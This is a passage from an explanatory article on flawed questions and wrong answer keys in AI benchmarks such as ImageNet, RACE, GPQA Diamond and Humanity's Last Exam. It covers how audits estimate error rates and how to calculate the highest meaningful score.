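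For ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs, the confirmed error rate was 5.8%. Northcutt and colleagues then had experts review 1,934 of the photographs, about half of which the model had not flagged. The experts found problems with 41% of the flagged photographs and 16% of the unflagged ones. But 89% of ImageNet was unflagged, so those photographs add about 14 points to the error rate, raising the estimate to about 20%. Most of the errors were therefore among the unflagged photographs. In over half of the unflagged photographs with problems, the given label was correct but so was another label.

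The other drawback is that reviewing only a model's failures tends to raise its score too much. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 100 flawed ones. Two equally capable models, A and B, each get 810 of the 900 sound questions right and happen to match the key on 40 flawed ones, so both score 85%. Auditors review the 150 questions that A missed and remove the 60 flawed ones. A then scores 850 out of 940, or 90.4%. B had matched the key on 24 of the 60 removed questions, so it scores 826 out of 940, or 87.9%. A full audit would give both models 90%.

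Overly strict auditors widen the gap. If they also reject 10% of the sound questions they review, they remove nine of model A's real mistakes and raise its score to 91.3%. In a random audit, the same strictness would remove right and wrong answers in proportion. Vendrow and colleagues reduced the unfairness between models by reviewing the failures of every model they tested. The physicists who reviewed only GPT-5.6-Sol's failures on Humanity's Last Exam could not do this.

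MMLongBench-Doc, a test with 1,082 questions about long PDF documents, had the same problem. To revise it, Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, started from questions that one system had answered confidently without getting credit. Zhang corrected 106 entries, 26 of which had a wrong answer. One gave the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods as 60.3%, although the allowance fell from 156 to 62, a change of −60.3%. For ten more, the dataset included the wrong document, so no system could have answered the question.

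The 106 corrections amount to 9.8% of the dataset, but Zhang says that they come from a biased part of the data and that the overall flaw rate "remains unmeasured". Only a random audit would establish it, and nobody has run one. A capable system also disagrees with the key on about 95 counting and listing questions where Zhang could not prove the key wrong. The same system scores higher on the new version, but part of the rise comes from a new scoring method, in which a language model judges whether an answer means the same as the reference, so the effect of the corrections alone is unknown.

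### Do the rankings change?

Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 image-recognition models on ImageNet before and after correcting the labels they had confirmed as wrong, and the ranking hardly changed. But on the mislabeled photographs alone, the order nearly reversed. NASNet, the best model under the original labels, fell to 29th under the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the systematic mistakes in the labels and so get credit for repeating them.

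The choice of photographs may partly explain the reversal. They are the ones that a ResNet-50 model flagged and for which people agreed with its alternative label. This favors ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably similar models such as ResNet-18.

Northcutt and colleagues also simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labeled photographs. With corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once mislabeled photographs made up about 9% of the set, up from 2.9% in the original. A modest share of errors can therefore reorder models with similar scores, particularly if some of them have learned the errors, but it doesn't usually reorder models whose scores are far apart.

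### Automated screening

Several teams now use models to choose which questions people should review. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) used the probabilities that models assign to each option. They replaced the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious, and flagged questions that the models still got wrong.

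This left 30 of the 4,000 questions from four benchmarks. On review, 21 were side effects of the method. For example, if a question asks which option is *not* a mammal, any city name is a correct answer. The other nine had possible flaws, such as a wrong answer key or a garbled option.

To measure how many flaws the city-name method misses, Song and Park tested it on 373 MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues' experts had already checked. The experts had found nine flawed questions. The method flagged two questions, both flawed, so its recall, the share of flawed questions it found, was 22%. Adding a language model that judged whether each question was clear raised recall to 44%, but seven of the 11 flagged questions were sound. Because there were only nine flawed questions, both recall figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 6% to 55% without the language model and 19% to 73%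 with it. Either way, the method is useful for finding some flawed questions but not for showing that a dataset is clean.

A question's labeled answer may also be wrong if stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to miss it. Land and Bikel applied this idea to 114 models and seven benchmarks, four of which test how well models judge which of several responses is better. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong label. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

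These results are impressive, but the method missed more than four in ten flawed items. The flagged group contains about 710 flawed items, while 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items is about 550 more. The verdicts also came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of other models, not from people, so a question with a flaw that all the models overlooked would count as sound.

People reject many of the questions that software flags. The cybersecurity audit in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same wrong answer. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a panel of models to find doubtful labels for the meanings of words in sentences, and had people decide by a two-thirds vote. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, experts reviewed questions that an early run of models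 had singled out. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, review a study that flagged clinical pharmacology questions when two models agreed on an answer other than the key.

| Audit | Flagged items reviewed | Share found flawed |
|---|---|---|
| *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* | 363 | 58% |
| Pharmacology study in Moore and Diana | 11 | 55% |
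| Northcutt and colleagues | Ten test sets | 51% on average |
| Song and Park | 30 | 30% |
| *IslamicTurathBench* | 462 | 24% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | Reviewed by a model | 23.8% |

In the cybersecurity audit, a model made the decisions, and people who checked 50 of them agreed with 46. In the *IslamicTurathBench* audit, deleting every flagged question would have removed 350 sound ones, mostly questions that models find hard. The pharmacology figures imply that the models' agreement identified only 6 of 17 flawed questions.

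A program that checks questions for flaws can be highly accurate and still miss many of them. Moore and Diana discuss SAQUET, which checks questions against 19 rules for good exam writing and agrees with human labels 94.1% of the time. Because most questions break few rules, a program that never reported a problem would agree 93.1% of the time.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) use language models to check questions against a similar list of 19 rules. Their tool also looks for questions that appear online and options that give the answer away. The best model agreed with people on 82% of judgments about writing errors, while always answering "no flaw" would have agreed on 74%. They ran the tool on 12 benchmarks. It found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online and at least two broken rules in every HellaSwag question. Models scored lower on questions with several writing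 errors, and removing those questions changed the models' ranking more than removing random questions did.

However, the rules mostly concern form. A question that breaks one, such as by offering "none of the above", may still have a single right answer, and none of the rules covers whether the answer key is correct. So the share of questions that break a rule is not an invalid-question rate.

Balepur and colleagues also found that repairs can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding options written by a language model. These were meant to be wrong, but some were implausible and others were also right. When Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with those of Gema and colleagues on 100 shared questions, they found one case in which a human expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A repaired question therefore needs the same blind check as a new one.

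Some teams let models decide which questions to remove. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, used three models to check 15 Arabic test sets and removed a question only if all three objected to it. This removed 5.3% of the questions, including one whose answer key puts NATO's membership at 15, though it is now 32. Like human judges, all three models may make the same mistake.

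Errors in the audit software can also go unnoticed. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) changed the format of answer labels on two benchmarks, but the scoring program ignored every change, so an unchanged score would not have shown whether the format mattered.

Software can search for online copies, spot formatting faults and list the most suspicious questions first for reviewers. People still have to decide whether a doubtful question is flawed, and estimating the rate of flawed questions still requires a random sample. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* recommends adding a random set of unflagged items to a model-led review, much as Northcutt and colleagues did with ImageNet.

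Suppose software flags 100 questions in a test of 1,000. Reviewers check all 100 and find 40 flawed. They also check 150 random questions from the other 900 and find six flawed, or 4%, which suggests about 36 flawed questions among the 900. The estimated total is 76, or 7.6%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 12%. Using the same 250 reviews on a random sample of the whole test would give a slightly wider interval, and the reviewers would find only about 19 flawed questions to repair instead of 46.

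## Calculating the highest meaningful score

A consensus check or an audit gives the share of flawed questions in a dataset. To calculate a human ceiling from that share, researchers also have to estimate how often a careful reader matches the answer key on the flawed questions. RACE's ceiling ranges from 81.7% to 94.5%, depending on that estimate and on the invalid-question rate.

### One minus the invalid rate

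The simplest formula is

ceiling = 1 − v

where v is the invalid-question rate. It assumes that a careful reader answers every valid question correctly and never matches the key on an invalid one. Lai and colleagues used it for RACE, which gave them ceilings of 95.4% for the middle-school questions and 94.2% for the high-school ones. RACE's test set has 1,436 middle-school and 3,498 high-school questions, or 29% and 71%, so the overall ceiling is 0.29 × 95.4% + 0.71 × 94.2% = 94.5%.

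The assumption that readers never match the key on invalid questions has little effect on the ceiling when few questions are invalid. If readers matched the key on a quarter of the questions that Lai and colleagues considered invalid, the ceiling would rise by only 1.4 points. The assumption matters much more with the 18.3% invalid-question rate from the Prolific judges, which gives a ceiling of 81.7%.

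The 12 students in the laboratory scored 84.7%, three points above the supposed maximum of 81.7%. If they never matched the key on an invalid question, they would have had to answer 104% of the valid ones correctly. The excess comes from the high-school part, where the students scored 82.2% and the calculated maximum is only 77.5%. The students' score is based on about 216 answers and could be off by five points either way, so the comparison alone doesn't refute the calculated maximum.

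The stronger objection is that people do sometimes match the key on invalid questions. A reader who thinks that both "positive" and "enthusiastic" describe an author's attitude still picks one of them, and has a fair chance of picking the one the teacher had in mind. Even when no option is right, a blind guess among four matches the key a quarter of the time. Allowing for blind guesses changes the formula to

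ceiling = 1 − v + v/k

where k is the number of options. For RACE this gives 81.7% + 18.3%/4 = 86.3%. That is probably still too low, because a reader who can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of matching the key.

### Partial credit for invalid questions

Berzak and colleagues estimated the credit for each invalid question from the options that the judges had marked as correct. A valid question scores 1, and an invalid one scores

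credit = 1/m

where m is the average number of options that the three judges accepted. A judge who found no correct answer counts as accepting all four, since a reader in that position can only guess. The ceiling is the average score over all the questions.

If one judge accepts two options, another accepts three and the last finds no correct answer, which counts as 4, then m is (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3 and the question scores 1/3. The formula assumes that the gold answer is among the options the judges accept and that a reader picks one of those options at random.

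This method gives a ceiling of 88.8% for RACE and 97.9% for OneStopQA. Berzak and colleagues don't report the average credit for an invalid question, but their figures imply it. On RACE, the valid questions contribute 81.7 points, so the invalid ones contribute 7.1. Dividing 7.1 by 18.3, the percentage of questions that are invalid, gives a credit of about 0.39 per invalid question.

| Questions | Valid | Invalid | Ceiling | Implied credit per invalid question |
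|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, middle school | 92.0% | 8.0% | 94.7% | 0.34 |
| RACE, high school | 77.5% | 22.5% | 86.4% | 0.40 |
| RACE, all | 81.7% | 18.3% | 88.8% | 0.39 |
| OneStopQA | 96.6% | 3.4% | 97.9% | 0.38 |

The credit for an invalid question must fall between 0.25 and 0.5, because all three judges must object to the question, and each judge who objects either accepts at least two options or is counted as accepting four. With an invalid rate of 18.3%, the ceiling must therefore fall between 86.3% and 90.9%. Nearly all the difference from the 2017 ceiling of 94.5% comes from the higher invalid rate rather than the scoring of invalid questions.

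The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. The judges saw equal numbers from the two school levels, and a plain average of 94.7% and 86.4% would be about 90.6%. Weighting by the test set's mix gives

(1,436 × 94.7% + 3,498 × 86.4%) / 4,934 = 88.8%

which matches the published ceiling. So 88.8% is the right figure to set beside a model's score on the whole test set, while a model that has taken only the high-school part needs the 86.4%.

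By this method, flawed questions account for 11.2 of the 15.3 points the students lost on RACE, and the students' own mistakes for the other 4.1. Subtracting the 7.1 points of partial credit from their score leaves 77.6 points out of a possible 81.7, so they would have answered about 95% of the valid questions correctly. The same calculation for OneStopQA gives 97%. These are believable scores for careful students, unlike the 104% that the simpler formula implies.

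The judges saw 648 RACE questions, so sampling error alone could move the 88.8% ceiling by about two points either way, or somewhat more because the questions came in threes from the same articles. The rule is also lenient toward doubtful questions. If two judges accept two options each and the third accepts only one, the question counts as valid and scores 1, whereas the 1/m formula would give it 0.6 (m = 5/3).

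Other judging errors could move the ceiling in either direction. If a third of the questions the judges rejected were sound but hard, those questions would deserve full credit, and the ceiling would rise to about 92.5%. If 2% of the questions that passed have a wrong gold answer, a careful reader would be marked wrong on those as well, and the ceiling would fall to about 87.2%.

### Wrong answer keys

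Wrong gold answers need a formula of their own, because a good reader does worse than chance on them. Suppose a share e of the gold answers is wrong, each question has k options with exactly one right, and a reader gets a share a of the questions truly right. When the gold answer is right, the reader matches it with probability a. When it is wrong, the reader can match it only by making a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − a, and by making the same mistake as the key, which happens one time in k − 1 if mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. The expected score is therefore

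score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(k − 1)

For example, on a four-option test with 6% of its gold answers wrong, a reader who is truly right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06/3 = 89.4%, and a perfect reader scores 94%. On a two-option test with 20% of its gold answers wrong, a reader who is truly right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and a perfect reader scores 80%.

Wrong keys move scores toward the chance level, which is 25% in the four-option test and 50% in the two-option one. Someone who guesses blindly already scores at that level, so their score doesn't change. In the two-option example, true accuracies of 80% and 90% become scores of 68% and 74%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to six.

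Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of true accuracy from the score:

a = (score − e/(k − 1)) / (1 − ke/(k − 1))

In the four-option example, a model that scores 90% has a true accuracy of about 95.7%. A model that scores 97% would need a true accuracy of 103%, so the formula's assumptions don't hold for that model.

The main assumption is that the reader's mistakes are independent of the key's mistakes. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds on a program's true error rate when the two are related. A rough bound is that true accuracy lies within e of the score, because the two can differ only on questions with wrong gold answers. A model that scores 90% on a test with 6% wrong keys has a true accuracy between 84%, if it matched every wrong key, and 96%, if it answered all of those questions correctly.

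Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a related result for classifiers. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the highest possible expected score is 1 − e, and a classifier that is always right achieves it. In their two-class example, each item has a 25% chance of being mislabeled, so the best expected score is 75%.

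Their proof requires that, within each class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. The proof also concerns the expected score over an endless supply of items, while a benchmark has a fixed list of questions. Chen, Ye and colleagues calculate that, on 1,000 items, a program's measured score has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its expected score by more than 4.8 points, assuming the program has not already seen the answers.

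### Agreement between annotators as an upper limit

Many researchers have used a different ceiling that doesn't require finding flawed questions. They have two annotators label the same items and treat their rate of agreement as the highest score a system can reach. They argue that because the answer key comes from people, if one careful person matches another only 80% of the time, nobody should expect a machine to match people more often.

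The idea was in use by 1992, when Gale, Church and Yarowsky published *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, about programs that choose which meaning of a word applies in a sentence. They based their upper bound on the premise that researchers can measure performance only as well as they can get reliable judgments from people. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) offers some evidence for the idea. They hypothesized that annotators' agreement approximates the upper bound for programs that judge the sentiment of social media posts. The programs came close to that agreement on three of their datasets, including Polish and Slovenian tweets, but a gap remained on three others, including English tweets.

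Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that inter-annotator agreement is the upper limit on machine performance. They found six papers that state it outright, but none cites a source, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either. The search found six papers with 20 systems that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. Their median score was 0.836, and the median agreement was 0.75.

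Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. The papers often measure annotators' agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and the system's performance with F1, which doesn't. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the two are still comparable when annotators mark phrases in a text, because chance agreement is then close to zero. That argument doesn't apply to a yes-or-no task such as spotting lies in court testimony, where the annotators' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. Testimony is also true or false whatever the annotators think, so their agreement needn't limit how well a system can detect lies.

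The claim fails even when the comparison is fair. Suppose two annotators choose between two labels, each is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A system that is always right agrees with either annotator 85% of the time. This is 10.5 points higher because only one party makes mistakes instead of two.

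Working backward gives a better ceiling. If two equally accurate annotators agree on a share A of two-label items, and one of them supplies the key, then a perfect system's expected score is

ceiling = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 80% agreement this is 88.7%. The formula again assumes independent mistakes and a single right answer for each item.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, dropped the assumption that each item has a single right answer and tested the claim in the title with simulations. In the first, each item was a number, and two simulated annotators labeled it "yes" with a probability that rose with the number. Both labeled the same 100 test items, and each labeled half of 1,000 training items. A simple statistical model learned from the training labels. Over 100 repetitions, its average F1 against the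 annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 for the annotators against each other. The corresponding kappas were 0.35 and 0.16.

A model can agree with an annotator more often than another annotator does by always giving the more likely label, as models can learn to do on Natural Questions. For example, if annotators label an item "yes" 80% of the time, two annotators agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always answers "yes" matches either of them 80% of the time.

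Real annotators may be more consistent than these, and real models may understand their task less well, so Richie and colleagues ran a larger set of simulations. They varied how consistent the two annotators were, how much their thresholds for "yes" differed, and how much information the model lacked. When the model lacked information, annotators based their labels on two numbers and the model was given only one. Richie and colleagues also tested models whose answers varied randomly, as people's do. They ran 400 simulations for each of the 54 combinations.

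The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 cases. When the model answered consistently, it lost in only one of 27 cases. In that case, the annotators were very consistent, shared the same threshold and relied substantially on the number that the model couldn't see. Differences between the annotators' thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise and ended up closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model also won in the case that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between the annotators, a small difference in thresholds and a model with a small blind spot.

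These simulations show that agreement is not a strict limit, since one counterexample is enough, but they are weaker evidence about how often real systems exceed it. Richie and colleagues chose how much information to hide from the model, and even at the maximum, the hidden number had only half the weight of the visible one. A model that misses most of what people use to decide would score below their agreement, and most systems in Boguslav and Cohen's data did score below it.

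Agreement is still useful for predicting how hard a task is. In the first simulation, the model scored higher in the runs where the annotators happened to agree more, and Boguslav and Cohen found a similar correlation in published results. *SemClinBr*, a paper on Portuguese clinical notes, quotes an earlier team that called agreement "an indication of how hard a recognition task is" and not an upper bound.

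Gale and colleagues had applied the idea to choosing between word meanings, and later results on that task tested it. *Recent Trends in Word Sense Disambiguation* (Bevilacqua, Pasini and colleagues, 2021) reports that systems had passed an 80% "glass ceiling" set by annotators' agreement. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports 95.6% for the best model on a corrected version of the standard test. It also cites a study in which one human expert scored 91.25% on 400 of the test's items before the latest correction, so the 80% limit was too low even for people.

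Models still struggle on items where experts disagree. A panel of models flagged 363 items as suspicious, and three professional lexicographers all chose the same meaning on only 35.5% of them. GPT-5.5, the model with the 95.6% score, got 66.1% on the 307 of these items that stayed in the test. After the team merged closely related meanings, the lexicographers agreed on 63.1% of the items and the model's score rose to 87.0%. Part of the rise in the model's score is automatic, since merging meanings can only turn wrong answers into right ones.

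The agreement method would set the ceiling for RACE far too low. If two Prolific workers each answered 74.8% of the questions correctly, and their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on about 58% of the questions. The 12 students and RoBERTa all scored far above 58%.

### Why a system can exceed any of these ceilings

Every formula here applies to someone who answers by reading. A system trained on thousands of similar questions can also learn the test writers' habits and use them to match the answer key even where no reader could justify the answer. This is easy on RACE because it has 87,866 training questions from the same sources as its test questions.

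To test how much a model could learn this way, Berzak and colleagues trained RoBERTa on RACE without the passages. It answered 47.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 39.3% for the Prolific workers who saw only the questions and options. When they removed the questions too, leaving only the four options, it still got 40.0%. RoBERTa's correct guesses seem unrelated to people's. Both answered the same 18% of questions correctly, about what we would expect from two independent guessers with these scores (0.393 × 0.471 = 18.5%). People therefore mostly didn't notice the patterns that helped RoBERTa.

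Habits like these can lift a score past the partial-credit ceiling. Suppose a system answers every valid RACE question correctly and matches the key on 47.1% of the invalid ones, the rate RoBERTa reached without the passages. It scores 81.7% + 0.471 × 18.3% = 90.3%, which is 1.5 points above the 88.8% ceiling. A system that also used the passages could match the key more often. Models have scored above the RACE ceiling.

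A system can score above the limit of 1 − e for wrong keys when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the answer key was written by a script that ignores the word "not", which makes 6% of the gold answers wrong. A careful reader scores 94%. A system trained on other questions answered by the same script could learn to ignore "not" and score 100%. Chen, Ye and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the item's content.

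Land and Bikel found one system that may have gone further than its peers in this way. They tested several reward models, which score other models' responses and help to train them. On items their method had flagged as mislabeled, one of these, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the wrong label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. It did this only on tests of which response is better, not on factual multiple-choice questions. Its training data included 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, so it may have seen some of the test items or similar ones. Its developers may also have tuned it to do well on these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell from its answers which had happened.

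## Questions that crowd workers cannot answer

Anyone who reads English well can judge a RACE question, but a question about organic synthesis or quantum noise needs a judge with years of training. Such judges are scarce and expensive, and one question may take them half an hour or more. A team can rarely afford more than two judges per question, so there is no majority when they disagree.

The judges may also know less than the question's writer, since two chemists with doctorates may know little about each other's specialties. When a judge rejects the writer's answer, either the question is flawed or the judge is wrong, and often nobody else on the project can tell which.

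### How GPQA's builders checked their questions

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a four-option test in biology, physics and chemistry by David Rein and colleagues. According to an NYU blog post by one of its builders, an expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field answered it and gave feedback. The writer revised the question once, and a third expert answered the new version. Three skilled people from outside the field then tried the question with unrestricted web access. These non-experts could not judge whether a question was sound, but their answers showed whether a clever person could look it up.

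The post estimates that each question takes two hours of work in total, with 30 minutes for the writer, 15 for each expert validator and 20 for each non-expert. At almost $100 an hour, each question costs nearly $200, compared with $9.10 for QuALITY. The non-experts actually spent over 35 minutes on each question, partly because they could earn large bonuses for correct answers. The whole dataset cost about $120,000.

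According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, while non-experts chose it 34% of the time, nine points above chance.

Some of the 35% of disagreements came from validators' mistakes rather than flawed questions. The builders read all the validators' comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate from 65% to about 74%. The builders use this to estimate the share of questions with an objective answer, so up to 26% of the questions they collected may be flawed. Some of the remaining disagreements are probably also validators' errors that nobody admitted, but a validator may sometimes have given in too easily to a writer who seemed sure.

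A physics question about Kraus operators, which describe how noise changes a quantum state, shows how hard it can be to sort valid questions from invalid ones. The first validator admitted to a careless mistake and liked the question "a lot". The second objected that the wording was wrong because the operators belong to the process, not the state. The writers revised questions only once, after the first validator, so the faulty wording stayed in. A physicist later also found an error in one of the formulas, but could still tell which option was meant to be right.

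### The Diamond subset

The standard version of GPQA has 448 questions, but most model developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198. A question qualified for Diamond if both expert validators answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get the question wrong.

The expert rule removes flawed questions effectively. Suppose that 20% of the collected questions are flawed, and that a validator matches the key on 30% of those and on 74% of the sound ones. The average would then be about 65%, which matches the observed figure. Two independent validators would both match the key on 9% of the flawed questions and 55% of the sound ones, so only about 4% of the questions that pass would be flawed. The true share could be higher, since validators may share a misconception with the writer, and the rule lets some questions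 pass despite a validator's wrong answer. The builder estimates that 74% to 100% of Diamond questions are objective, and guesses that the true share is toward the upper end.

However, Diamond's questions were chosen based on the validators' answers, so those answers cannot also provide a fair human score for Diamond. A new expert would score lower than the validators did. Suppose experts answer 60% of the questions with 85% accuracy and the other 40% with 35% accuracy, so they again average 65%. Keeping only the questions that two experts both get right leaves mostly the easier kind, and a third expert would score about 80% on them. The increase from 65% to 80% comes from dropping hard questions as well as bad ones.

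LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results, reports an expert accuracy of 81.3% on Diamond. This is the accuracy of the validators whose answers decided which questions were included. If the figure averages both validators, it is below 100% only because the rule allows a validator's mistake if the validator admits it, and one of the two must have been wrong on about 37% of the Diamond questions. The figure is close to the 80% in the example by coincidence.

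The non-experts' score has the opposite bias. At least two of the three non-experts had to miss each Diamond question, so their average score cannot exceed 33%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* nevertheless lists 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts beside the 198 Diamond questions. Both figures come from the larger set, and 34% is above the maximum possible on Diamond.

Getting an unbiased score from new experts would cost about $5,000 at the builders' rates, if one expert spent 15 minutes on each Diamond question. Finding the experts would be harder than paying them, since most people with deep expertise already have good jobs.

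### Which Diamond questions are flawed?

Land applied the test for questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. It flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it covered (3.6%), compared with 4.6% across all the benchmarks in the study. In one of the six, the reader must favor the forms of a molecule that are "most likely to be biologically active", which leaves room for opinion.

Nobody checked whether the six answers are wrong. Land counted all the GPQA labels as correct because only specialists could verify them. On the flagged questions, weaker models guess almost at random, while stronger ones tend to agree on the same plausible option that the key marks wrong. Their agreement could mean that the key is wrong, or that the option is convincing but wrong, as the question's writer intended.

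LabIndex also reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or 16, may be invalid. If so, current models match the answer key on many of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking on September 1, 2026, with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. It missed nine, so it must have matched the key on at least seven of the 16, while random guessing would match about four. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 96.3%. GPT-4 had scored 39% when the benchmark was released.

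Fewer questions may be flawed than Epoch AI estimated, or the models may have memorized the public answers or learned to predict the writers' mistakes. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

GPQA used disagreement among experts to filter questions, while Humanity's Last Exam began with the failures of models. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, January 2026), nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the 2,500 public questions. About 41% are mathematics questions. Roughly a quarter are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer.

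Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Before submitting a question, they had to test it on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if all but one did. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

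Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions in their fields. Each question got one to three reviews, mainly to help the writer improve it, and organizers and expert reviewers approved the final selection. Reviewers did not have to verify the full solution, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes per question. After release, the makers paid people to report errors and removed questions that a web search could easily answer.

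### Why filtering by model failure collects wrong keys

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its answer key is wrong. The model check cannot distinguish the two, so it keeps almost all questions with wrong keys and discards many sound ones.

Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have a wrong key, and that a filter removes the questions on which models give the keyed answer. Models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so 190 of those remain. They match a wrong key only 5% of the time, so 47.5 of the 50 remain. Of the 237.5 questions left, 47.5 have a wrong key, so the filter has raised the error rate from 5% to 20%.

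If e is the share of submissions with wrong keys, a is the models' accuracy on sound questions and m is how often they match a wrong key, then

wrong share after filtering = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The problem gets worse as models improve.

| Models' accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 760 | 47.5 | 5.9% |
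| 50% | 475 | 47.5 | 9.1% |
| 80% | 190 | 47.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |

The same thing happens with ambiguous questions, since a model that picks a defensible answer also fails if the writer had another in mind.

About 19% of the 70,000 attempts to write a question for Humanity's Last Exam passed the model check, leaving 13,000 questions. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and models gave the same wrong answer on 5% of those, about 3,300 of the surviving questions, or 26%, had wrong keys before any reviewer saw them. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true starting rate. Writers could also alter a question and try again, so the attempts covered fewer than 70,000 separate questions. Rewording a question until every model fails it may make it less clear.

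GPQA's requirement that most non-experts fail also raises the share of flawed questions, but by much less, because non-experts miss most of the sound questions too. In the earlier example, where 4% of the questions that passed expert review were flawed, the requirement would raise that share to about 4.5%.

Model-based filtering is still a reasonable way to make a test hard. But the surviving questions need much more careful checking than a random sample of submissions would, and a few minutes per question is not enough.

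### How many of the exam's answers are wrong?

Before release, the makers had students from top US universities solve two samples of 200 questions in full. When a student flagged an error, organizers, auditors and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. After the first round, the makers removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble, such as ones that depended on rounded numbers. In the second round, the "expert disagreement rate" for the public set was 15.4%.

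If that figure comes from the second sample alone, sampling error gives it a range of about 11% to 21%. The true rate could be higher, because the students may have missed errors outside their specialties and question writers had a say in whether their own questions were wrong.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for searching scientific papers, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own agent and independent specialists to compare the exam's answers with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that about 30% of the answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed papers, about 50% had support, and about 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

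The makers responded in the *Nature* paper with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several reviewers checked each question, authors could reply, and the disagreement rate was about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 30%, when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The choice of rule therefore explains more than half of the gap between the two reviews.

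A single reviewer's judgment can also be unreliable. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer. Some questions draw on the contributor's own laboratory work, which published papers may not confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers looked for an answer that would be right without the options.

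The first and third points are convincing, but the second is weaker. A contributor's unpublished result may be correct even if it contradicts the literature, but nobody else can check it. A model that gives the answer best supported by published evidence would then be marked wrong, even though most specialists would accept its reasoning.

Other audits have covered more of the exam. *HLE-Verified*, by a team at Alibaba, sorted the 2,500 questions into 668 that were sound as written, 1,143 that it repaired and 689 whose validity it could not settle. For each of the 689, it notes the kind of specialist needed to resolve the question.

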